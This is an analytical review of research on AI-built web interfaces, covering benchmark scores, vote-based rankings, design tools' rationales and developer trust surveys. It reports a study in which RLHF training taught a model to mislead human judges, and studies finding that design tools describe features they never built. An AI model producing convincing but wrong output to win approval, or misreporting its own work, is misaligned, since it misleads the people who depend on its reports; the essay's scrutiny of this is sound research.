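The appearance of a model's interfaces can be evidence of its general ability, at least when the comparison runs from very weak models to very strong ones. The UI2App results suggest that appearance stops being a useful guide once most of the candidates look good. The correlation may also be inflated, because the same AI grader gave both sets of scores after seeing the same screenshots and code. An attractive page could have raised the score it gave the code, just as attractive cash machine screens led students to think the machines were easier to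 use.

A builder looking at a preview wants to know whether that page works, and a correlation between models also doesn't answer that question. To answer it, researchers would have to compare pages made by the same model and see whether the better-looking ones work more often. WebIGBench and UI2App have the material for such an analysis, but neither paper reports one.

### Which models the tests used

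The benchmarks differ in what they gave the models as well as in the models they tested.

| Benchmark | Models tested | What the models received |
|---|---|---|
| MV-Bench | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 Plus, GLM 4.6V | A screenshot, the data and a list of interactions |
| WebIGBench | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, InternVL3.5, Qwen-VL-Max, GLM-4.5V | A series of screenshots, with or without a list of actions |
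| UI2App | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5, GLM-4.6V | Screenshots only |
| WebCompass | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and five Qwen3-VL models | A written specification, screenshots or a video |

None of these is among the newest models. UI2App did use a GPT-6 model, but only as the grader.

The accessibility study by Huq and colleagues used newer ones, and most of its sites passed every functional test, in sharp contrast to an interaction score of 12%.

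Some of the difference is probably due to progress. But the tasks were also easier in some ways. A course catalogue or a meal planner has less to coordinate than a dashboard of linked charts, and the agents did not have to work out the behaviour from pictures. We can safely conclude only that the low scores from MV-Bench and UI2App are not failure rates for an ordinary website built with a current tool.

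### How votes can reward looks

If models are better at appearance than at function, this may be partly because of how people rank and train them. Many leaderboards rank models by votes between pairs of answers. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one for code. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the site runs both programs and shows the results at the same time so that a faster model gains no advantage. The user can try the results and edit the code before voting for one of them, a tie or "both bad".

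The site turns these votes into a ranking by giving each model a strength, written β. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

p = e^βi / (e^βi + e^βj)

and the site chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes. If one model's strength is 0.4 higher than another's, it should win about 60% of the time. The formula works from wins and losses alone. A vote from someone who spent ten minutes testing both pages counts the same as one from someone who glanced at them.

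Suppose that model A makes better-looking pages and model B makes pages that work better. Among voters who only look, A wins 60% of the time. Among voters who use the pages, B wins 80% of the time. If one voter in five uses the pages, A's overall share of wins is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

and A ranks above B. With these invented numbers, B overtakes A only when more than a quarter of voters use the pages.

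Real voters may not be that careless. Zhuo and colleagues introduced running code because people judge programs badly from the text alone, and they ranked models only on votes where the code had run and the conversation had lasted at least two rounds. But running the code also makes looks easier to compare. In the paper's example, a request for a photo gallery, the better answer becomes "visually obvious" once both programs run, though looks may be what a voter wants from a gallery.

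The rankings in *ArtifactsBench* closely matched those of WebDev Arena, a site where people vote on generated web pages. One exception was OpenAI's o3-mini, which did somewhat better on the benchmark than with voters. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to strengths in robustness, running speed and how easily a programmer could extend the code, and suggest that human votes may underweight such qualities. This is one interpretation of one model's result, but it is plausible because a voter who uses a page for a minute has little chance to see any of these qualities except speed.

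Votes can affect training as well as rankings. A developer can use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then train the page-writing model to score well on it. If voters seldom notice a broken save button, the reward model is unlikely to learn to penalise one. A visual-quality reward based only on screenshots cannot penalise that fault at all.

AI graders are also less reliable when they see only screenshots. In *ArtifactsBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better in about 75% of cases when it saw only screenshots, and in 91% when it also saw the code.

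Training on votes or screenshots remains a possible cause of the gap, but the benchmark papers do not show that any company trained its design tool this way. Zhao's simpler explanation is that a model copies what it can see and has to infer the rest. That could produce an editor that accepts no typing even if the model was never trained on votes.

### Training on approval and training on behaviour

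An older experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), examined the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers the model produced before and after this training were correct. Some answers were about a long text and others were short programs.

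The training made the answers more convincing without making them more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions about texts and 18.3% for the programs. Nobody intended to make the model misleading. It learned to produce answers the judge would approve, because the training rewarded approved answers equally whether they were right or wrong.

This supports the general worry but applies only partly to polish. The wrong programs passed the simple tests that people wrote for them, but they tended to be harder to read, not prettier. The experiment also used models of its time and did not include interfaces. An equivalent study would train a model on votes about generated pages and count the faults that voters missed before and after the training.

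An alternative is to reward a page for working, as methods published in 2026 such as WebCoder and TeleGen do. The scripts in MV-Bench could be used to calculate such a reward. For example, a script could click a bar and give a point if the line chart then shows only that clinic. A chart that doesn't change after the click would earn nothing, however attractive it is. Zhao and colleagues propose using their scripts to give models this kind of feedback while they write a page.

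A reward script checks only the interactions that somebody listed, so training on it doesn't reward a model for getting anything else right. Wen's programs illustrate the risk, since they passed people's tests but were still partly wrong. It is also hard to write tests that accept every good design. Chen and colleagues point out that a search box may respond to the Enter key, to a button or to each letter as the user types, and all three are correct. A script that only presses Enter would wrongly mark down a page that uses one of the other methods instead.

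Builders can get some of the benefit without waiting for better training. In WebIGBench, most models succeeded more often when given a plain list of what the user would do. The dental practice's owner could write one before she opens the tool: choose a time, enter a name, confirm, cancel, and check that the time is free again. She can put the list in her request and then work through it herself on the finished page.

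## Design tools whose explanations do not match what they built

Design tools usually explain what they designed and why. This explanation, the design rationale, might state that a booking page adapts to small screens, has enough colour contrast and works from the keyboard. It often reads like a professional designer's notes, so both the page and its explanation can seem polished. Imteyaz and colleagues compared such rationales with the interfaces that came with them. They use the term "design theater" for confident rationales that have little to do with what the tool built.

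### 120 interfaces and their rationales

The researchers wrote 24 tasks, eight in each of three tiers. Structural tasks tested how a tool organised information, and styling tasks tested how it used colour, type and spacing. Functional tasks tested how the interface behaved, for example when someone reserved a date and time, entered their details and confirmed. Each tier ranged from simple pages to complex systems for several groups of users.

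ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, v0 and Bolt each attempted every task at default settings, which produced 120 interfaces. The tools had to write plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, without libraries of ready-made components.

The researchers extracted the statements in each rationale that were specific enough to check, such as "I will add a dark mode toggle", and left out vague ones, such as a promise of a user-friendly design. Two evaluators independently compared each statement with the interface and rated it as fully, partially or not implemented. They then discussed their disagreements, and a third evaluator settled any that remained. Agreement before the discussion was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

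These ratings give the Thinking Fidelity Score (TFS):

TFS = (full + 0.5 × partial) / total

Suppose a rationale describes ten features of a booking page. If the tool built six of them, half-built two, and left out two, the score is (6 + 0.5 × 2) / 10 = 0.70.

The five tools averaged 0.75, ranging from 0.53 for Firebase Studio to 0.87 for Claude. Scores averaged 0.79 on structural tasks and 0.81 on styling tasks, but only 0.66 on functional tasks. Claude scored 0.85 on functional tasks, slightly higher than on structural ones, while v0 scored 0.83 on structural tasks and 0.56 on functional ones. The 95% confidence interval for v0's functional score runs from 0.36 to 0.77, so eight tasks are too few to tell how far to trust its rationales.

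### Why 0.75 does not mean that a quarter of the features were missing

A half-built feature earns half a point, so the average score does not show exactly what share of rationales the tools failed to implement. Imteyaz and colleagues summarise that share as roughly 25%, but a score of 0.75 could come from a page with three-quarters of the stated features complete and the rest missing, or from a page with half of them complete and half partly built. The average therefore implies that at least 25% of the statements were not fully true, and that at most 25% described something wholly absent.

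"Absent" also covers features that the tool built in a different way. If a rationale describes tabs but the page has a good menu instead, the statement scores zero. This is a fair way to score a description, but a low score doesn't always mean a worse page. The score also gives a missing colour theme the same weight as a missing confirmation step, and a tool could improve its score by making fewer statements.

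Some mismatches may be innocent, because a tool can describe its plan before writing the code and then change the plan or fail to carry it out. The researchers collected everything the tools wrote before, during and alongside the code, which would include such plans. If nobody corrects the plan, the builder is still left with a false description of what was built.

### Requirements that the tools missed

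The researchers also used a Principle Adherence Score (PAS), which doesn't depend on the rationale. They built two design principles into each request without naming them. For example, a request might mention that patients often pick the wrong day, which implies they need a way to go back. Evaluators scored each principle 1 if the interface implemented it and 0 if it didn't, and the PAS is the average of the two scores.

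With eight tasks per tier, each tool had 16 functional principles to implement. Four of the five tools scored 0.06 or less, which means each implemented at most one of the 16. The last column of the table below shows the published scores as counts.

| Tool | Model | TFS, all tasks | TFS, functional tasks | Functional principles implemented (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 |
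| Bolt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-5 Thinking | 0.80 | 0.75 | 6 |
| v0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Firebase Studio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0 |

Together, the tools implemented 63 of 80 structural principles and 59 of 80 styling principles, but only 9 of 80 functional ones. This is consistent with the benchmarks in which generated interfaces looked better than they worked.

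The tools missed functional principles such as showing the system's status, letting users undo or leave an action, and preventing errors or helping users recover from them. On a booking page, a patient might press "Confirm", see no sign that anything is happening, and press it again, booking two appointments. Another might choose the wrong day and have to start again because there is no way to go back.

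The sharp drop in the score may overstate how badly the tools would do in ordinary use. The score gives no credit for partial attempts, and the researchers acknowledge that banning libraries may have lowered it, because functional principles take more effort to implement from scratch. The models also date from 2025.

In the functional scoring, Claude's pages did most of what its rationales described but implemented only one of the 16 principles that the requests implied. Claude probably never stated most of the missing principles concretely in its rationales, so a page can have serious gaps even when its rationale is largely accurate.

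### Whether expert language reduces scrutiny

Imteyaz and colleagues argue that a rationale written in professional language makes a design seem deliberate. A reader without design training may take the rationale as evidence that the tool has dealt with usability and accessibility, and so inspect the page less closely.

The study tested no users. It shows that the tools' rationales often do not match their interfaces, but not how often builders notice the mismatch or whether a rationale changes what they check or publish.

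The paper cites an experiment that only partly supports its claim that persuasive reasoning reduces scrutiny. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people enter six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers varied whether the reasoning contained an error and whether it ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt or neither.

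People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended confidently and 84% when it ended hesitantly, although the added closing sentence contained no factual information. An error in the reasoning reduced acceptance only from 94% to 86%, but accepting an answer with flawed reasoning was not always a mistake. In the Miami example, the reasoning puts the city in California but the answer is still correct. Every participant could see the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without it.

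A larger experiment did include answers without explanations. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each. Participants saw an AI's answer to each question, and the answers were right half the time. The figures below are for answers without links to sources.

| Participants' response | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
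|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% |

The fall in follow-up questions comes closest to direct evidence of reduced scrutiny. But someone who gets a bare "yes" may ask a follow-up question just to get the missing explanation. When the AI gave links to sources, adding an explanation did not significantly reduce how often people opened them. Participants also did not spend less time on answers with explanations, so the explanations seem to have satisfied them without making them hurry.

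### More trust, but not always more errors

Explanations raise trust fairly consistently. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that help explain a model's predictions, such as a heatmap marking a suspected fault on a circuit board. Each person saw every chart with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The written explanations raised trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5, and people's sense that they understood the model from 3.61 to 3.96.

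Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. However, Truss and colleagues did not test whether people understood the models better, and they acknowledge that the text may have created an "illusion" of understanding. They also didn't measure reliance or whether people caught errors. Some of the added trust may have been reasonable, because the text could contain evidence about performance. For example, the circuit board text reported that heatmaps had helped inspectors catch 93% of defects, up from 82%.

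In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems and help from an AI that solved half of them correctly. People who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning trusted it more and found it more appealing than people who saw only its answers, but they did not solve more problems. A third group saw the full reasoning and did worse, though that group used a different model and had to press a button to see the answer.

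All three groups greatly overestimated how well they had done. The overestimation was linked to how appealing people found the AI, not to how much they trusted it. The researchers consider this consistent with processing fluency, one proposed explanation for the aesthetic-usability effect. It could also apply to a smoothly written design rationale, but the experiment did not vary writing quality.

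It is less clear whether explanations make people accept more wrong answers. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. Participants could not solve most of the problems themselves, so they had to rely on the AI's output. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

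| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this only weakly. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, and the full reasoning did not raise it. Both raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points, so on balance they helped. People shown arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but with only 25 people per group, each judging four wrong answers, a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

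Developers are better placed than these participants because they can try the page. The most relevant experiment would give developers the same faulty page, with either a detailed rationale or just a message that the page is ready, and compare how well they tested it.

### The rationale as a checklist

A rationale can also help careful readers, because it gives them claims to check. Someone who knows little about accessibility might never think to test a page without a mouse, but if she reads in the rationale that the tabs work from the keyboard, she can try it.

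| Statement in the rationale | How the builder could check it |
|---|---|
| The layout adapts to phones | Open the page on a phone |
| The text has accessible contrast | Measure the text and background with a contrast checker |
| The tabs work from the keyboard | Put the mouse away and try to open each tab |
| The page saves each booking | Make a booking and look for it in the database |
| The design suits nervous patients | Ask some nervous patients to use it |

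The last statement is the hardest to verify, and it resembles the vague claims that the TFS leaves out. Imteyaz and colleagues found that different tools produced fairly similar layouts and overall looks for the same request, but had no human designs for comparison. They warn that a rationale may name a particular audience while the page follows familiar defaults.

There is some evidence that people use explanations as checklists. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, many participants described checking the AI's logic step by step, and some became wary when the reasoning contradicted the answer. One wanted separate steps to see where the answer was "going in the wrong direction". These are self-reports, and the researchers did not record how thoroughly participants checked.

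Kim and colleagues found behavioural evidence too. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. An explanation can therefore expose an error, at least when the contradiction is easy to see. With a design tool, the builder has to compare the text with how the page behaves, which takes more work.

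Making claims easier to check can encourage people to check them. Xu et al. (2026) found that people using AI to write climate stories looked at more sources, and trusted the tool more, when it had indicators to help them verify its claims. But many people won't check even when it takes one click. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that came with links.

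Spot checks are also less likely to catch an error as rationales become more accurate. If 87% of a tool's statements are true and a builder checks three at random, the chance that she finds nothing wrong is about 0.87³, or 66%. She would do better to check the high-stakes statements first.

The main weakness of using a rationale as a checklist is that it misses requirements the tool never mentioned. A builder could confirm every statement about a booking page and still publish it without a way to undo a mistake. Working through a long list might even make her more confident that the page is complete. She therefore also needs questions that don't come from the tool, such as what a visitor sees while a booking is going through, how to reverse a wrong choice and what happens after an invalid entry.

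She could also prompt the tool for arguments against its own design, as in the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested. None of the studies above tried this with interfaces, and the tool may miss the undo button again.

Sun and colleagues recommend that systems check whether a rationale is consistent with the answer before displaying it. Tool makers could similarly make the list more reliable by testing the finished page against each statement and correcting any that are false. Correcting only the text would raise the TFS without improving the page, but the builder would at least know which features were missing.

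## What developers and non-developers say they check

A design rationale works as a checklist only if the reader checks the design against it. Many programmers say they check AI output, and surveys and recorded sessions provide the best evidence that developers don't overtrust it. However, most of this evidence concerns code rather than interface design, and much of it is self-reported.

### Trust among programmers

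Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), based on more than 49,000 responses to the company's annual survey of programmers, reported that use of AI tools had risen while trust in their output had fallen. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% the year before. Jeffrey's *Software developers use AI more than ever, but trust it less* gives 29% for the same survey, and Stack Overflow has since given 31%. The figures may cover different groups of respondents, but all are about a third or less.

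In its next survey, Stack Overflow (2026) asked people how much they trust AI output at work and let them choose the conditions. The question received 14,304 answers.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
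| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The increase in trust that Stack Overflow reports, from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, is hard to interpret because the survey offered different answers each year. Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust, so a programmer who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks counts as trusting it in 2026, though she might have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy. The 6.6% who trust AI with important decisions are a better guide to how many programmers might be overtrusting it, though some of them may have good reasons to trust it.

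Programmers also seem to avoid using AI for risky work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live software. Daws's *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (2026) reports that manual checks still control what reaches production.

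Whether the most popular answer reflects calibrated trust depends on what people count as verifying. A web page seems easy to verify because a developer can look at it and click through it in a minute. A developer who counts that as verification can sincerely say that she trusts only what she has verified, and still publish a page with unlabelled form fields and an open database.

### Programmers at work

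*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that developers stay in control. The researchers watched 13 programmers with at least three years' professional experience use AI agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the programmers chose themselves. The nine who were working within their expertise all carefully reviewed every change the agent made. The programmers gave the agents only a few steps at a time, with a median of 1.8 per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never ran more than six at once.

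Another 99 experienced developers answered a survey. On average, they had to change the agent's code about half the time. Twenty-three said agents were unsuitable for writing code that needs no changes or checks, while five said they were suitable. None thought agents could replace human decision-making.

These results are hard to reconcile with widespread overtrust, but the participants may have been more careful than most. People probably review code more thoroughly when a researcher is watching. Only 6% of the GitHub users invited to the survey replied, and Huang and colleagues deliberately recruited people interested in AI tools. Enthusiasts might be expected to trust the tools more, so the respondents' caution is more striking, but they aren't necessarily typical. The conclusion that professionals "do not vibe code" also goes too far, since 54 professionals in *From Prompting to Verification*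 reported that they do.

Even experienced programmers may check more like vibe coders when a task is unfamiliar. Three programmers working on such tasks did not necessarily read the agent's code, and checked its work mainly through the interface, though one also used a debugger. One of the three, who was building a login system, reviewed the agent's plan and refused some software it tried to install. But a login screen that lets the right person in can still have a serious security fault.

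In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026; not the WebIGBench team) found a similar mixture of caution and haste. They gave 76 people, mostly recruited from software engineering classes, 25 minutes for a programming task in Python or Java, and let 62 of them use any AI assistant. Afterwards, all the participants divided a recording of their own screen into intervals and labelled what they had been doing and why.

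Interviews with 14 of the participants showed that developers often treated AI suggestions as drafts to keep, adjust or send back. One said, "I always need to double-check what ChatGPT gives me." The labels partly support this, because participants who had AI spent a larger share of their intervals evaluating suggestions than those who didn't. They also ran code more often and read less. Many pasted in the AI's code, ran it, and moved on if it seemed to work, without trying to understand it.

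Of the 62 people with AI, 32 finished every part of their task, but only ten got every part right. Some of the other 22 may have known about their mistakes and run out of time. Still, treating a suggestion as a draft offers limited protection if the only test is whether it runs. (The people without AI did worse, but they were not a fair comparison group, because the researchers put those who rarely or never programmed with AI there.)

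One study offers some evidence that programmers rarely accept work because it looks good. Before drawing up their own list of biases, Zhou and colleagues sorted 2,013 actions by 14 programmers using a list that predates AI assistants. They found only ten actions, by two students, in which someone chose an option by its appearance, compared with 338, by 12 people, in which someone relied on a tool without evaluating it. One programmer who "did not want to deal with HTML" asked ChatGPT to write his whole dashboard in Python and pasted in the result without reviewing it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until he got a version that ran without errors.

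The counts include actions that did not involve AI, and looks can influence people without their showing it. The sessions were also mostly programming, rather than deciding whether a finished page was good enough to publish. But the counts suggest that when programmers accept AI code carelessly, saving effort is a more common reason than admiring how it looks.

### Impressions of AI help and measured results

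Programmers can be wrong about how much AI helps them, even on work they know well. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, experienced maintainers of open-source software took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, as Huang and colleagues report. *From Prompting to Verification* cites the trial as evidence that perceived productivity gains do not always match measured times. AI agents have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The mismatch is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, because it is easier to judge how long a task took than whether a page has hidden defects. However, the trial measured speed, and developers who misjudge their speed may still check their code carefully.

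### Non-developers, novices and professionals

Researchers at Massey University in New Zealand ran the survey in *From Prompting to Verification* to find out how experience affects vibe coding. They recruited participants through the recruitment website Prolific and analysed answers from 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

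The researchers compared the groups with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and tests whether the groups' ranks differ more than expected by chance. The effect size, epsilon-squared (ε²), estimates how much of the variation in ranks is associated with group membership, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The table gives each group's median answer and p-values adjusted for the number of statements tested.

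| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | p | ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.884 | 0.000 |
| AI code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly when run | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.437 | 0.012 |
| I run AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.485 | 0.000 |
| I test or review AI code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.259 | 0.015 |
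| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.636 | 0.000 |
| If an error occurs, I reprompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.068 |

Non-developers were at least as likely as professionals to agree that AI code can look right but hide deeper problems. This counts against a simple account of overtrust, in which people who can't program trust an app that seems to work because they don't realize it could be flawed.

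Participants also reported how often they check AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always do, and about 45% of novices said they often do. The only people who said they never do were non-developers. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042 on a chi-square test and 0.013 on a Kruskal–Wallis test). The published chi-square value implies a fairly small effect size, with a Cramér's V of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

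The answers to this question are weaker evidence of a difference in checking than they seem. The groups responded similarly to two closely related statements, about running code unchecked and reviewing it carefully. Respondents could also have understood "checking" differently. A professional might read every line, while a non-developer might open the page and see if it loads, and both could answer "always". Even among the professionals, more than half did not answer "always".

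The groups differ more clearly in what they do after something goes wrong. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of debugging, and more likely than either other group to give up because they couldn't understand the code. These habits matter when a booking form shows an error message, but not when the form looks fine and fails to save anything.

### Whether people see risks and fail to act on them

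The researchers interpret their results as a "perception–action gap", in which all three groups are aware of the risks but less experienced people are less able to act on that awareness. They present this as a hypothesis for behavioural studies to test, because their own data were all self-reported.

Such a gap would matter for interface design, since warnings would do little for people who already know the risks. But the survey only partially supports it. People can agree that AI code "hides deeper problems" without knowing what those problems are. Someone may have picked up the idea from the news and not know that a database needs access rules. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask about particular risks, such as security faults, so the groups could differ a lot in how well they understand them.

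The paper also compares groups rather than comparing each person's beliefs with their actions. Suppose half the non-developers see the risks and check everything, while the other half see no risks and check nothing. The group would show moderate awareness and moderate checking, even though every member acted on their beliefs. Comparing each person's answers about risk with their answers about checking would be a better test, and the survey already contains the data for it.

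Self-reports may distort the results in either direction. Professionals know they are supposed to check code and may overstate how often they do. Non-developers have less professional reputation to protect and may admit more readily that they skip it. The experience groups are also a little unreliable, since a quarter of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could match over four weeks put themselves in a different group the second time. This kind of misclassification tends to hide real differences. People who take surveys on Prolific are also used to online tools, so other non-developers may know less about the risks.

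Follow-up regressions accounted for how long people had vibe coded, how many hours a week they spent on it and how much they coded without it. With these factors included, the group people belonged to no longer predicted how often they checked, but the amount they coded without vibe coding did. Each step up the scale for that kind of coding went with about 15% higher odds of more frequent checking (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%). Practice may teach people to check, or careful people may do more of their own coding. The result doesn't show that professional status is irrelevant, because coding by hand is a large part of what makes someone a professional.

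An earlier review by the same researchers, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), had less encouraging results. It collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blogs, forums and articles, and found that people frequently skipped tests, used the output unchanged or asked the AI to check its own work. However, it excluded accounts in which experienced developers supervised the AI critically and did not skip checks, so it shows how people skip checks but not how common this is.

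The survey's most serious limitation as evidence about generated interfaces is that its questions were about code. Only about a third of each group had vibe coded a web or mobile app, while scripts and hobby projects were more common. Respondents answered no questions about whether a page was easy to use, worked from a keyboard or treated customers fairly, and none saw a polished page next to a rough one.

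### Programming skill and design skill

Programming experience probably helps people find some hidden interface defects more than others. A professional programmer knows that a form has to send its data somewhere and may think to check the database, but she may have no particular training in how people recover from mistakes, which wording confuses them or when persuasion becomes manipulation. Even faults in the code can fall outside her expertise, as they did for the student developers who checked how a page looked and missed its accessibility problems. The resistance to polish that managers showed in Atlassian's experiment also may not extend to interfaces.

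Surveys give some hints that trained designers are harder to impress with AI-generated designs than developers are, as we would expect if design training makes people more sceptical. Figma (2025), which sells design software, surveyed 2,500 designers and developers who use its products in seven countries. According to Fast Company Middle East, 67% of the developers said AI improves the quality of their work, compared with 40% of the designers. *AI First Designer*, by adplist, gives the figures as 68% for developers and 40% for designers.

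The gap is large, but the two groups were probably thinking of different tools. Developers use AI mostly to write code, and Fast Company Middle East suggests that the benefits of code generation are clearer. Developers can also test code, as adplist points out, while design quality is more subjective. So the designers may have judged AI more strictly, or AI may have been worse at their work.

According to adplist, 32% of designers in Figma's survey trusted AI output, almost the same as the 33% of programmers who trusted the accuracy of AI code in Stack Overflow's survey that year. The questions and samples differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but these figures give no reason to think that designers are much more distrustful than programmers.

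A more recent survey asked how people use AI output. UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026) covers 1,478 designers and builders in 18 regions. UX Tools ran it independently, with money from sponsors, and has published the data. UX Tools (2026) gives these answers to the question of how far people trust AI-generated output in their work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| First drafts, which I edit heavily | 34.2% |
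| Exploration only | 29.2% |
| Review before shipping | 24.7% |
| Ships with minor tweaks | 8.1% |
| I don't use AI output | 2.4% |
| Full trust, no oversight | 1.4% |

Most of these people treat AI output as raw material, much like the programmers Wu and colleagues interviewed. UX Tools reports that 32.8% trust AI for production "with review", but that figure includes the 8.1% who make only minor tweaks, which doesn't necessarily involve reviewing the output. Including those who trust AI fully, about one in ten may be publishing its output with little checking. Some of them may be making low-stakes pages, where that is reasonable.

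In a survey by the investment firm Designer Fund (2026), the most common challenge designers reported with AI was unreliable output quality. Designers who notice unreliable output are at least looking for faults, but the complaint doesn't show which faults they find. They might reject clumsy layouts and still accept an elegant one containing a form that doesn't work.

Testing whether design training helps would require designers and programmers to judge the same generated interfaces. *UI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for tools that build apps from text, already has professional designers compare AI-built sites. They see two sites side by side, without knowing which tool made each, and choose the one they would be more likely to deliver to a client. Asking programmers and people with neither skill to judge the same pairs would show how often the groups disagree.

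Participants in the benchmark choose the better of two sites, even if both are unfit to publish. A test of overtrust would also need to include planted faults and have participants decide whether to publish. Programmers might be better at finding a form that doesn't save its data, and designers at noticing that a patient who picks the wrong day can't go back. If so, a small team would benefit more from having a programmer and a designer test the page than from having two programmers do it, and a founder working alone would need help with both kinds of fault.
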